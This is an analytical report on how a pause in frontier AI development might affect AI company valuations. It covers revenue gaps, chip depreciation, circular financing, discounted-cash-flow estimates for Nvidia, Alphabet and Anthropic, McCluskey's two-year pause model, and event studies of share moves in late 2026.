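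The companies most at risk are those that can't withstand a delay. Microsoft can leave a site half-built for a year, but a smaller builder with a $10 billion loan at 15%, the highest rate TS Lombard found among such firms, would owe $1.5 billion in interest that year even if no one rented its computers. TS Lombard expected the largest companies to survive a crash while weaker cloud companies and independent model developers defaulted, with credit losses of $125 billion to $190 billion.

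Even the largest technology companies have commitments that barely appear on their balance sheets. Meta sold 80% of a $30 billion data center project in Louisiana to a joint venture that borrowed $27 billion. Meta backed the debt by committing to rent the site for 20 years, but because the contract consists of five four-year leases, little of that debt appears on its balance sheet. TS Lombard estimated such hidden liabilities across the industry at $1.5 to $2 trillion. A hyperscaler that stopped building would still owe rent on sites like this one, so Luria's cash windfall would be smaller than the drop in construction suggests.

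## The view that AI valuations would fall with or without a pause

Few of the crashes that these forecasters modeled would require government action. Investors might conclude that AI will never earn enough to justify what they paid. Sceptics who expect this think a pause would at most make the loss happen sooner. Their claim that AI shares are overpriced doesn't depend on any change in the law, unlike the carbon bubble argument, which holds that fossil fuel companies are overpriced because climate limits would leave much of their reserves unused.

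### Too little revenue for so much building

Ramzanali (2026) wrote in *After the AI Crash*, a March report for a policy center at Vanderbilt University, that "the AI economy has a math problem" because companies were investing trillions of dollars on the basis of revenues in the tens of billions. J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain & Company put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. In 2025, OpenAI took in $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion.

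Bain's target is higher partly because it measures the revenue that companies would need to fund $500 billion of new data centers every year, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* explained in December 2025. This implies that companies would spend a quarter of their revenue on building. Bain expected the industry to fall $800 billion short, but that would still leave revenue of $1.2 trillion a year, many times what the labs earn.

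J.P. Morgan's target may be too low. It comes to 13% of the $5 trillion invested. Even if data centers cost nothing to run, they would have to earn that much every year for about 15 years to repay the investment with a 10% return, and few of today's chips are likely to be worth running by then.

### Chips that age faster than the debt

Equipment with a short life has to earn its cost back quickly. If it costs K, lasts n years and must return r a year, then the income it needs each year, after running costs, is

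A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

To return 10%, a $100 billion data center must earn about $11 billion a year if everything in it lasts 24 years, $26 billion if everything lasts five years, and $40 billion if everything lasts three. The bonds behind Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana, run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). The building may last that long, but Meta or another tenant will have to replace the chips several times.

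The Bulletin warned that data centers and chips "may suddenly become stranded assets." It cited Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who writes that AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years because better designs overtake them, and that heavy use also wears them out. After the dot-com crash, newcomers bought internet fiber cheaply and used it for decades. Kshirsagar doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would help newcomers in the same way, since the established companies could still afford the latest ones.

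Some of the stranded equipment would belong to electricity companies, which plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, much of it to serve data centers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that long-distance transmission lines would stay useful after a crash, but much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary. Households that own no AI shares could have to pay for it. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special electricity rates for large customers, and some regulators are working on exit fees for data centers that close early.

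The useful life of a chip depends on demand as well as engineering. When computing power is scarce, customers may still pay to use a three-year-old chip, but in a glut it may not earn enough to cover its electricity. The argument from short-lived chips therefore partly depends on the revenue gap.

### Suppliers that pay their own customers

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports a $7 billion profit. If investors expect the same profit every year and value the company at 25 times its profits, the deal adds $175 billion to the chipmaker's market value before any outside customer has paid anything. If the lab then fails to attract customers, the chipmaker loses future sales and its investment at the same time.

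The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined real deals of this kind in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarized the report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They counted 14 deals since 2023, in which investors supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The commitments exceed the funding by $450 billion, so the AI companies must raise at least that much from customers or new investors.

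Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the companies that received the money hold about 320 billion of the debt. The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value just when the revenue tied to them is in doubt.

Oracle, which builds and leases data centers, shows how much can depend on one customer. According to the economist Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, OpenAI has placed orders with Oracle worth about 300 billion dollars. Oracle's market value is about 400 billion, and its share price has halved in a year without any pause. Kotlikoff fears a chain of defaults if OpenAI cannot pay. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, also sees a danger in separate deals that rely on the same customer.

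Circular finance does not prove that AI shares are overpriced. Suppliers have long lent to their customers, although Ramzanali thinks that buying customers' shares on this scale is new. If the labs' own customers pay enough, the suppliers' early investment will have been a good one.

### How the warnings have fared

The Bulletin article's claims about weak demand have not held up well. It cited census data suggesting that AI use at large American companies might already have peaked, and research finding that most business trials brought no return. By March 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were each bringing in revenue at a rate of about $19 billion a year, nearly five times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Ramzanali reported that Anthropic expected no profit before 2029, but the company already had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

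Nvidia reported a 117% rise in data center revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Drop Puts IMF Warning on AI Financing in Focus* (2026). This is weaker evidence against the sceptics than the labs' sales are, because Nvidia's sales are its customers' costs. They show that companies want chips, but not that the chips will pay for themselves.

If the two labs' combined revenue doubled every year from its March level of 38 billion, it would reach J.P. Morgan's 650 billion in spring 2030 and Bain's 2 trillion in late 2031. This calculation understates the industry's revenue because it leaves out what Alphabet, Meta and Amazon earn by adding AI to their own products, but it also assumes a growth rate that few companies sustain for that long. In early December, a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets gave the sceptics more support.

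The early warnings were also costly to follow. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) cited valuation models that put the prices of risky assets well above what fundamentals justified. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the Nasdaq exchange, did not peak until October 6, 2026, so an investor who sold on the warning would have missed most of a year's gains.

Kotlikoff reported that by November 1 the index had fallen 8% from that peak and Nvidia 13%. Alphabet lost 13%, or about $500 billion, in two days after announcing that it had invested another $51 billion in AI in three months and planned to spend more. Kotlikoff takes this as a sign that shareholders now regard extra AI spending as worse than waste. Investors had also just learned that spending would rise, so the fall reflects more than one quarter's spending. Still, it shows that AI shares can lose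 hundreds of billions of dollars over ordinary business news.

### How far prices might fall

In one of the largest estimates, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman calculated that a crash like the one of the early 2000s would wipe out about 33 trillion dollars, more than a year of American GDP (*What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, January 2026). The S&P 500 fell by half in the dot-com crash, and American shares are now worth almost twice GDP, so a similar fall would erase roughly one year's output. The Bulletin quoted a similar estimate from Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's chief economist, that American households would lose more than 20 trillion dollars and foreign investors 15 trillion.

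Both figures cover the whole stock market, including companies that have little to do with AI, and neither comes with a probability. Oliver Wyman also relied on Furman's estimate that AI investment accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Furman's later estimate, which adjusts for imported hardware, is much smaller. The article also describes a milder path, in which prices fall without a wider crash because they never reached dot-com extremes and the largest technology companies have cash.

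The IMF's warning of October 2026 is conditional too. Vamvakidis and Wu write that faltering investment and profits could trigger a fall in AI-related prices, but they also describe AI companies' earnings growth as exceptional. Rising government bond yields could also trigger a fall by pushing up discount rates. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a Chinese-language news report (耿 and 刘, 2026), says the IMF thinks such shocks need not threaten financial stability unless existing weaknesses amplify them.

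There is strong evidence that AI shares could fall a long way without a pause, but much weaker evidence that such a fall is inevitable. A shareholder who says a pause would destroy real value may therefore be right.

### What a pause would add to the loss

If AI companies are overpriced, a pause causes only part of the fall in price that follows it. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a company priced at $1,000 billion.

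| Billions of dollars | Price is right | Price is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Market value today | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True worth without a pause | 1,000 | 600 |
| True worth with a pause | 500 | 500 |
| Fall that everyone sees | 500 | 500 |
| Loss that the pause causes | 500 | 100 |

An early fall also changes who bears the loss. Without a pause, some of today's shareholders would sell at the high price, and later buyers would take the loss. If a pause brought the fall forward, those shareholders would take the loss themselves, and people who had not yet bought would avoid it. Investors as a group would be no worse off for the change in timing, but the shareholders would know what they had lost, while the people spared would probably never know they had avoided a loss.

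A pause might save owners money. Hyperscalers planned about $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Ramzanali. If each dollar spent returned only 60 cents, preventing one year of that spending would save their shareholders $280 billion. Most of this saving would require a data center moratorium, since a training pause would let construction continue.

The sceptics' argument is weaker on how fast prices would fall. Prices that would have drifted down over five years might drop in a week if Congress passed a pause, and the sudden drop could cause defaults among heavily indebted builders that would have survived a slow decline. The pause would then be responsible for those defaults, even if share prices ended up at the same level either way. The government might also struggle to limit the damage. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt and borrowing costs leave policymakers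 much less room to support the economy than in the past.

### Who would get the blame

Nobody could observe the crash that would have happened without a pause, so opponents could blame the pause for the whole fall. Measuring share prices on the day of the announcement would not settle the dispute, because if the news made investors reconsider everything they believed about AI, the overpricing would disappear the same day and look like damage from the pause.

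Overpricing therefore does little to reduce resistance to a pause. Most people who hold a share think it is worth at least its price, or they would sell. The shareholders in the right-hand column of the table would expect a pause to cost them $500 billion and would fight it as hard as those in the left-hand column. Politicians would fear the drop in market value that voters could see. Executives who had overbuilt could blame the pause, and perhaps claim public money. If the government compensated owners for the whole drop in market value, it would pay $500 billion for $100 billion of damage. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies after a crash and wants the public to get something, such as shares, in return for any help.

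A pause would look much cheaper after a crash. If the company's price had already fallen to $600 billion, a pause would take away only another $100 billion. But anyone who considers AI dangerous would be taking a risk by waiting for a crash, and a crash is no substitute for a pause. It would make money for training scarce, but it would also put many chips on sale. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn stranded data centers into a public cloud and to keep funding AI research for public purposes. Unless a training pause also applied to the government, the next generation of models could be trained on that cloud, using machines that private investors had paid for.

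Political pressure might instead lower prices gradually, as in Oliver Wyman's milder path. That is hard to arrange, because if investors knew that a rule would take 30% off a share price over the coming year, their selling would lower the price right away. A gradual decline in valuations is more plausible when profits catch up with prices. If a company's profits double while its share price stays the same, the price falls from, for example, 40 times profits to 20 without anyone losing money.

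Limits on borrowing in the AI sector could make lenders safer in the meantime. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend such limits, including rules on how much capital banks must hold against AI loans and how concentrated those loans can be. The rules might slow construction a little, but fewer companies would be at risk of bankruptcy if valuations fell suddenly, whether because of disappointing profits or a pause.

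## How much of AI valuations depends on growth that a pause would stop

A pause in AI development could cost shareholders most of their investment if the share price depends on profits from years of rapid growth, but might cost them little if it reflects what the company already earns. Investors rarely publish the forecasts behind a share price, but analysts can estimate the growth that would justify it by putting the current price into a valuation formula and solving for the growth rate.

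### From a price back to a growth rate

The discounted cash flow formula has a term for every future year, but nobody can forecast them all separately, so analysts usually forecast a few years and then assume steady growth forever. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, give the standard formula, which puts everything after the last forecast year into one number, the terminal value. With a five-year forecast, it is

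V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + C₅/(1 + r)⁵ + T/(1 + r)⁵

T = C₅ × (1 + g)/(r − g)

Here T is the terminal value, r is still the discount rate, and g is the steady growth rate after year five. The sum is finite only if g is lower than r.

A hypothetical company produced $100 billion in cash this year. Investors expect that cash to grow by 30% a year for five years and by 4% a year after that, and they require a 10% annual return. Cash reaches $371 billion in year five. The cash from those five years is worth $849 billion today. All the cash expected after year five, called the terminal value, is worth $6.4 trillion in year five, or $4.0 trillion today. The company is therefore worth about $4.84 trillion, and more than four fifths of that is the terminal value.

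Someone who knows only the price and this year's cash can try different growth rates until the formula produces the price. Growth of 4% gives $1.73 trillion, 15% gives $2.74 trillion and 30% gives the actual price of $4.84 trillion, so buyers need 30% growth to justify what they paid. The $3.11 trillion difference between the values at 30% and 4% growth is the company's growth value, 64% of its price.

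| What happens to the company's cash | Value today, trillions of dollars | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 30% for five years, then by 4% | 4.84 | |
| Stays flat for two years, then grows by 30% for five years | 4.18 | −14% |
| Stays flat for two years, then grows by 30% for only three years | 2.89 | −40% |
| Grows by 15% for five years | 2.74 | −44% |
| Grows by 4% from the start | 1.73 | −64% |

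As in the earlier example, a delay costs far less than a lasting slowdown. The two paths with two flat years look the same until the pause ends, but one costs the owners almost three times as much as the other. In the cheaper case, the company still gets all five years of fast growth, only later. In the other, it loses two of those years for good, perhaps because regulators keep stricter limits on the industry or customers have found other ways to do the work. An investor pricing a pause needs to know whether the company can make up the missed growth.

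Kurz and colleagues object to this method because a single growth rate hides many separate guesses, such as whether a new product will work and whether a regulator will approve it, so two analysts who disagree can't find out where they differ. They would give each of those steps its own probability and value. An analyst would then model a pause by removing particular steps, which is more realistic than lowering the growth rate by a few points. They have tried their approach on one energy software company, to demonstrate it rather than to test its accuracy. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can forecast cash for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, however good the mathematics.

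Buyers may be basing what they pay on what others pay for similar companies, without considering future cash at all. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026), who teaches finance at New York University, calls this pricing a company, as distinct from valuing it, and he expected investors to price Anthropic and OpenAI. If they do, the formula still gives the growth that would justify the price, but buyers may not have forecast that growth.

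### Nvidia, Alphabet and Anthropic

The same calculation works for real companies, with profit standing in for cash and the same 4% growth after year five.

Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion on October 30, 2026. It reported a net profit of about $120 billion for its latest full fiscal year, which ended in January 2026. Its data center revenue has since more than doubled from a year earlier, so the calculation assumes profit has also doubled, to $240 billion a year. Alphabet was worth roughly $3.35 trillion after its two-day fall around the end of October, and made about $132 billion in 2025. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%. At that rate, its adjusted operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year before tax.

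| | Price as a multiple of yearly profit | Growth value at a 9% discount rate | At 10% | At 12% | Yearly growth needed for five years, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 21 | none | 16% | 37% | 8% |
| Alphabet | 25 | 18% | 32% | 49% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 203 | 90% | 91% | 94% | 75% |

The discount rate matters a lot for Nvidia and Alphabet but very little for Anthropic. A company growing at 4% forever is worth 20.8 times this year's profit at a 9% discount rate and 13 times at 12%. Nvidia's multiple is near the top of that range, and Anthropic's is far above it. The profit figure matters at least as much. If Nvidia still earned only $120 billion a year, its growth value at a 10% discount rate would be 58% of its price instead of 16%.

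Nvidia is more exposed to a pause than its low growth value suggests, because the calculation assumes that today's profit will continue. Most of Nvidia's customers are buying chips to expand. Suppose they own 100,000 chips and buy 70,000 this year, 60,000 to expand and 10,000 to replace worn-out ones. If they stop expanding next year but keep using the chips they have, they need only about 10,000 replacements, and Nvidia's sales drop by 86%. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

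In *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) considered Nvidia's high price better supported than OpenAI's because Nvidia was already making large profits from AI. The profits were real, but a pause that ended the expansion would eliminate much of them too. How much depends on whether companies that could no longer train new models would instead buy chips to serve more users.

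Alphabet's growth value depends on whether it is calculated from profit or cash. Profit calculations spread the cost of a data center over its working life, while cash calculations deduct it all at once. Alphabet had about $73 billion left in 2025 after paying for new equipment, and on that basis its growth value at 10% is 62%. Much of the difference is money that Alphabet spends on expansion and could keep if it stopped expanding, as Luria expects of the hyperscalers, so profit is the better guide to what the company would be worth without fast growth. Even the 32% probably overstates how much of Alphabet's value depends on AI development, because some of its growth value comes from advertising and other businesses that need no frontier models, and its profits may have risen since 2025.

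Anthropic's price depends almost entirely on growth. Damodaran valued the company at about $1.48 trillion, very close to the eventual offer price, assuming that its revenue would approach $1 trillion in 2036 with an operating margin of a little over 27%. To reach that level from the third-quarter pace of $67 billion a year, revenue would have to grow about 31% a year for ten years. It would have to grow 11% or 12% a year to reach the $200 billion in his worst case for 2036, and about 36% a year to reach the $1.5 trillion in his best case.

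Sceptics put the company's value far lower. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reported an estimate by the research firm New Constructs that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. That is close to the $128 billion that the formula gives for 4% growth at a 10% discount rate. The firm also calculated that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035.

A near-term setback can make such an investment a poor one even if growth resumes. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the ten-year return for a buyer at $2 trillion if Anthropic's revenue grew next year and then matched Alphabet's fastest ten-year growth rate. The buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year if next year's revenue is about $193 billion, but 2.2% to 4.5% if it is about $82 billion, which is less than the roughly 5% on a government bond. The return is lower because growth in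 every later year builds on a smaller base, as in the invented company's 40% loss.

The method works less well for OpenAI, which has no market price. Kurz and colleagues cite research showing that the headline valuations of start-ups average about 48% above the fair value of their ordinary shares, because the latest investors receive protections that ordinary shareholders lack. Applying the formula to OpenAI's headline valuation would therefore probably overestimate the growth its owners expect.

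### Growth without more capable models

Growth value is the part of a price that depends on growth from any source, but a training pause would stop only *scaling*, the training of more capable models with more computing power. A lab could still find new customers for its current models, and existing customers could use them more.

How much value a company loses in a training pause depends on how much of its growth needs new models. Suppose a pause covers two of the invented company's five years of fast growth. If its cash stays flat in those two years and it never makes up the lost growth, its value falls by 40%. If existing models keep spreading, so that its cash grows by 20% in each of those two years and by 30% in the other three, its value falls by only 15%.

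Spending on training and inference gives a rough idea of how much AI valuations depend on growth that a pause would stop. Anthropic recorded revenue of $16.3 billion and computing expenses of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Inference earns current revenue, while training is an investment in later sales. If half of the computing expenses went on training, a pause that cut training by 90% would save about $4.0 billion in six months, roughly as much as the company's positive cash flow in that period. The saving would be $2.0 billion if training's share were a quarter, and $6.0 billion if it were three quarters. A pause might therefore raise a lab's profits at first, if the lab could get out of its contracts for computing power or use the machines to serve customers.

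A lab may train new models mainly to avoid falling behind, so heavy spending on training would not prove that customers need better ones. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers poor by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared badly with those of rivals, including OpenAI's Astra. In June, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has a half-life of only six to 12 months.

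PitchBook's analysts saw a more durable advantage in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year and had 54% of the market for coding tools at large companies. Businesses build the tool into the systems they use to test and release software, which makes it hard to replace. These businesses might keep paying during a pause and even extend the tool to more of their staff.

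A lab that paused alone could lose customers to rivals within a year or so. If every lab had to pause, no rival could win those customers with a much better model, and labs would have much less commercial reason to race to train one. But companies behind the frontier could still catch up to whatever limit the pause set. Some release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that competition would push prices down. The industry might keep most of its sales while the leading labs earned less on each one.

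Existing models could probably support several years of growth as more businesses adopt them. They seem much less likely to take Anthropic to $1 trillion a year in revenue, 15 times its third-quarter pace. A training pause would therefore threaten the later and larger part of Anthropic's expected revenue, which accounts for most of its share price.

### What Anthropic has told investors about slowing down

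In early June 2026, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic published a statement saying that the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). Anthropic was more guarded in the prospectus it filed in October. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did too.

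Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company also admits this conflicts with safety, since its models may improve faster than it can develop and test protective measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a serious accident. Shareholders could therefore lose money if the company moves too slowly or too fast. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks these risks are.

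Anthropic's contracts would make a slowdown expensive. Some require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. Mills puts the computing commitments at $750 billion, while Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, gives nearly $901 billion for infrastructure. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would have to keep paying while its customers left for better models. An industry-wide pause would reduce the risk of losing customers, but Anthropic would still owe the payments.

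Outside shareholders have little power to stop Anthropic from slowing down. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. An entity owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. If the founders and the trust agreed to a costly pause, other owners could do little except sell their shares. That still gives them some influence, because heavy selling would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

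The same structure does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Legal experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the structure gives the company wide discretion over how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit conflicts with profit. Anthropic has also promised to give at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These promises reduce the founders' personal stake in the share price, but they also mean that good causes would lose money in a pause.

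### A model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey's May 2026 forecast on Bayesian Investor is an unusually detailed attempt to estimate how a pause would affect share prices. In his scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency strictly limits AI development to about the level of the best models released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. Some of the idle computing power goes to inference, which becomes cheaper and attracts more use.

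McCluskey assumes that the market will overreact briefly, as frightened investors and those who bought with borrowed money sell, and that investors, who are mostly rational, will then adjust prices to new forecasts of growth and interest rates. His median forecast is a 27.8% fall in the S&P 500, an immediate loss of about $20 trillion.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause, trillions of dollars | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
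|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 8 | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | 22 | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier labs | 3 | 69% | 64% |
| Companies that sell AI applications | 4 | 44% | 34% |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | 35 | 12% | 1% |
| Whole index | 72 | 28% | 18% |

Companies outside AI lose $4.2 trillion at first but recover nearly all of it within a year. By then AI companies account for almost all of the remaining loss, and the labs have hardly recovered. The chipmakers lose far more than Nvidia's growth value at any of the discount rates used above, which fits the accelerator effect.

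McCluskey also changed one assumption at a time to see how the immediate fall in the index would respond.

| Assumption | Range tested | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training | low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Yearly growth in available computing power | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% |
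| How strict the rules are after the pause | weak to aggressive | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| How many easy improvements remain | few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% |

When he varied the first two together, the fall ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%. Making the pause four times as long has little effect, adding only about two percentage points to the fall, while changing the rules that follow it adds almost six.

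This is because development never returns to full speed in the model. After the pause, AI progresses at 75%, 50% or 30% of its unregulated rate, depending on how strict the rules are, and the median forecast uses 50%. In that forecast, AI revenue reaches $26 trillion in 2040. Without a pause it would have passed that level in 2035, so a two-year pause leaves the industry more than five years behind. The invented company was hurt in much the same way when its growth dropped from 30% to 15%. McCluskey did not test a pause followed by a full return to the old pace, so we can't tell from his results how much a temporary pause alone would cost.

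### Where the forecast is weakest

The losses are large partly because McCluskey expects that, without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue would reach $201 trillion, more than six times the size of the present American economy. He describes the growth path as a guess about what investors will believe in 2028. If they expect more modest growth, they will have less to lose. He acknowledges that some of his assumptions are fairly arbitrary, but he published the code, so readers can change them.

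The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion is impossible, because the AI companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion and the whole index only $72 trillion. In the model's breakdown by sector, the same companies lose just under $16 trillion.

The impossible $840 trillion figure is 7.5 times the model's estimate of the AI revenue lost through 2040, which is $111.93 trillion in present value. McCluskey may have multiplied the lost revenue by a typical ratio of share price to sales. That ratio converts one year's revenue into a market value, so applying it to many years of revenue would count most of the loss several times. The $112 trillion also exceeds the value of the whole index, but this is less of a problem because revenue is not profit and some of it would go to companies outside the index. The forecast of a 27.8% fall does not depend on the $840 trillion,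 since the losses in the sector breakdown add up to 27.8% without it. Still, an error this large is a reason to trust the model's ranking of the sectors more than its percentages.

Interest rates also matter a great deal. McCluskey expects them to be about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, because a booming AI industry would compete for capital. If investors add four percentage points for risk, the discount rates are 11% and 15%. A company whose cash flow grows by 4% a year would then be worth 57% more with the pause than without it, even if the pause didn't help its business. This probably helps explain why companies outside AI recover so quickly in the model. He doesn't vary interest rates separately, so it is hard to tell how much worse the forecast would be if the pause failed to lower them.

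The forecast also treats the whole fall as a response to the pause itself, but prices would probably have fallen in stages during 2027 as a pause looked increasingly likely. The announcement might then move them by much less than 27.8%.

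## How share prices moved when an AI slowdown looked more likely

Between September and early December 2026, Amodei called for an AI slowdown, members of Congress introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, and voters approved local limits on data centers. No government imposed a pause during that period. Share price moves on the days of these events are a rough check on McCluskey's forecast, although other important news came out on almost all of those days.

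### What an event study can measure

Economists use an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They look at how the share usually moves with the market, work out what it would probably have done that day without the news, and subtract:

AR = R − (a + b × M)

R is the share's actual return on the day, M is the market's return, and a and b are estimates from the preceding months. The remainder, AR, is the abnormal return.

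Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually move 1.5 times as far as the market, and a, their average return when the market is flat, is zero. On the day a senator proposes a pause, the market falls by 1% and the chipmaker by 4%. The market's fall accounts for 1.5 points of that, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.5%. This may still be ordinary variation. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, falls at least this large happen on roughly one ordinary day in ten.

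An event study produces one figure for the day and can't divide it among several pieces of news. If oil prices jump on the morning of the senator's announcement, the abnormal return includes both effects. Researchers often average over dozens of similar events so that unrelated news tends to cancel out, but there have been too few AI slowdown scares for that. Comparing companies helps more, because higher interest rates hurt nearly all shares, whereas a stop to construction should hurt companies that sell data center equipment much more than companies that already own data centers.

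The method also captures only the effect of unexpected news, so a law that investors have expected for weeks may hardly move prices on the day it passes.

### September: a bill, then a call to slow down

On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Walker 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The announcement had no obvious effect on share prices, though a small effect would have been hard to see because OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. Roytburg treated September 14 as the day the debate over AI's existential risk reached the stock market.

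Sanders formally introduced the bill on September 23, and Casar followed in the House a day later, according to 格隆汇's *超级AI禁令吓崩全球科技，一场选举打翻AI牛市* (2026), a Chinese-language market column. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill included prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, and 格隆汇 adds that the government could force offending companies to dissolve. Yet both Nvidia and the Nasdaq Composite reached records in early October.

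Those records don't show that investors expected a pause to cost them little. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If the bill raised the chance of a pause from 0.5% to 1%, and a pause would take 27.8% off the S&P 500, the index should have fallen by about 0.14%, which is too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

Chip-related shares fell after Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday, September 12, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. On Monday Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, lost 6%. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq fell only 0.5%.

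Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips rose instead. That morning Alphabet gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%. Luria's explanation was that a slowdown would let the hyperscalers stop building and keep the cash.

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Roytburg noted that Brent crude oil had risen above $108 a barrel after attacks in the Middle East, that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. All of this is bad for shares in general, and it probably explains some of Nvidia's 3.3% fall. But expensive oil and high interest rates don't easily explain why Microsoft would rise while Nvidia fell. The difference in share price moves between companies that buy chips and companies that sell them is therefore better evidence of a slowdown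 effect than the fall in chip shares.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns part of OpenAI, fell by 13%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in September, so SoftBank was one of the few ways to bet on a frontier lab. Its fall fits McCluskey's ranking, in which the labs lose most. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, lost only 1.2%, which suggests investors did not expect chip orders to collapse soon.

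### November 4 to 11: the midterm elections

In the midterm elections of November 3, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data center construction, according to Gioino (2026) in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% the next day. Oil prices had fallen by more than 8%, and Gioino thought investors might also be counting on divided government to keep policy stable.

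Shares in companies that supply data centers had already begun to fall. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14% on November 4, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%. Nvidia fell by about 3%, while some of the largest technology companies gained. Asian markets then fell overnight, with South Korea's main index down more than 5%.

On November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. Stanciuc reported losses of 9.3% for Nvidia, 17.3% for AMD and 9.8% for CoreWeave. The hyperscalers fell 2% to 4%.

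Nvidia fell 4.9 percentage points more than the index. That gap may understate how much fear of restrictions hurt Nvidia, because Nvidia was the largest single drag on the index and the same fear may have pulled down other AI shares. Nvidia fell almost 11 points relative to shares in consumer staples, such as food and household goods, which were up 1.5% that afternoon.

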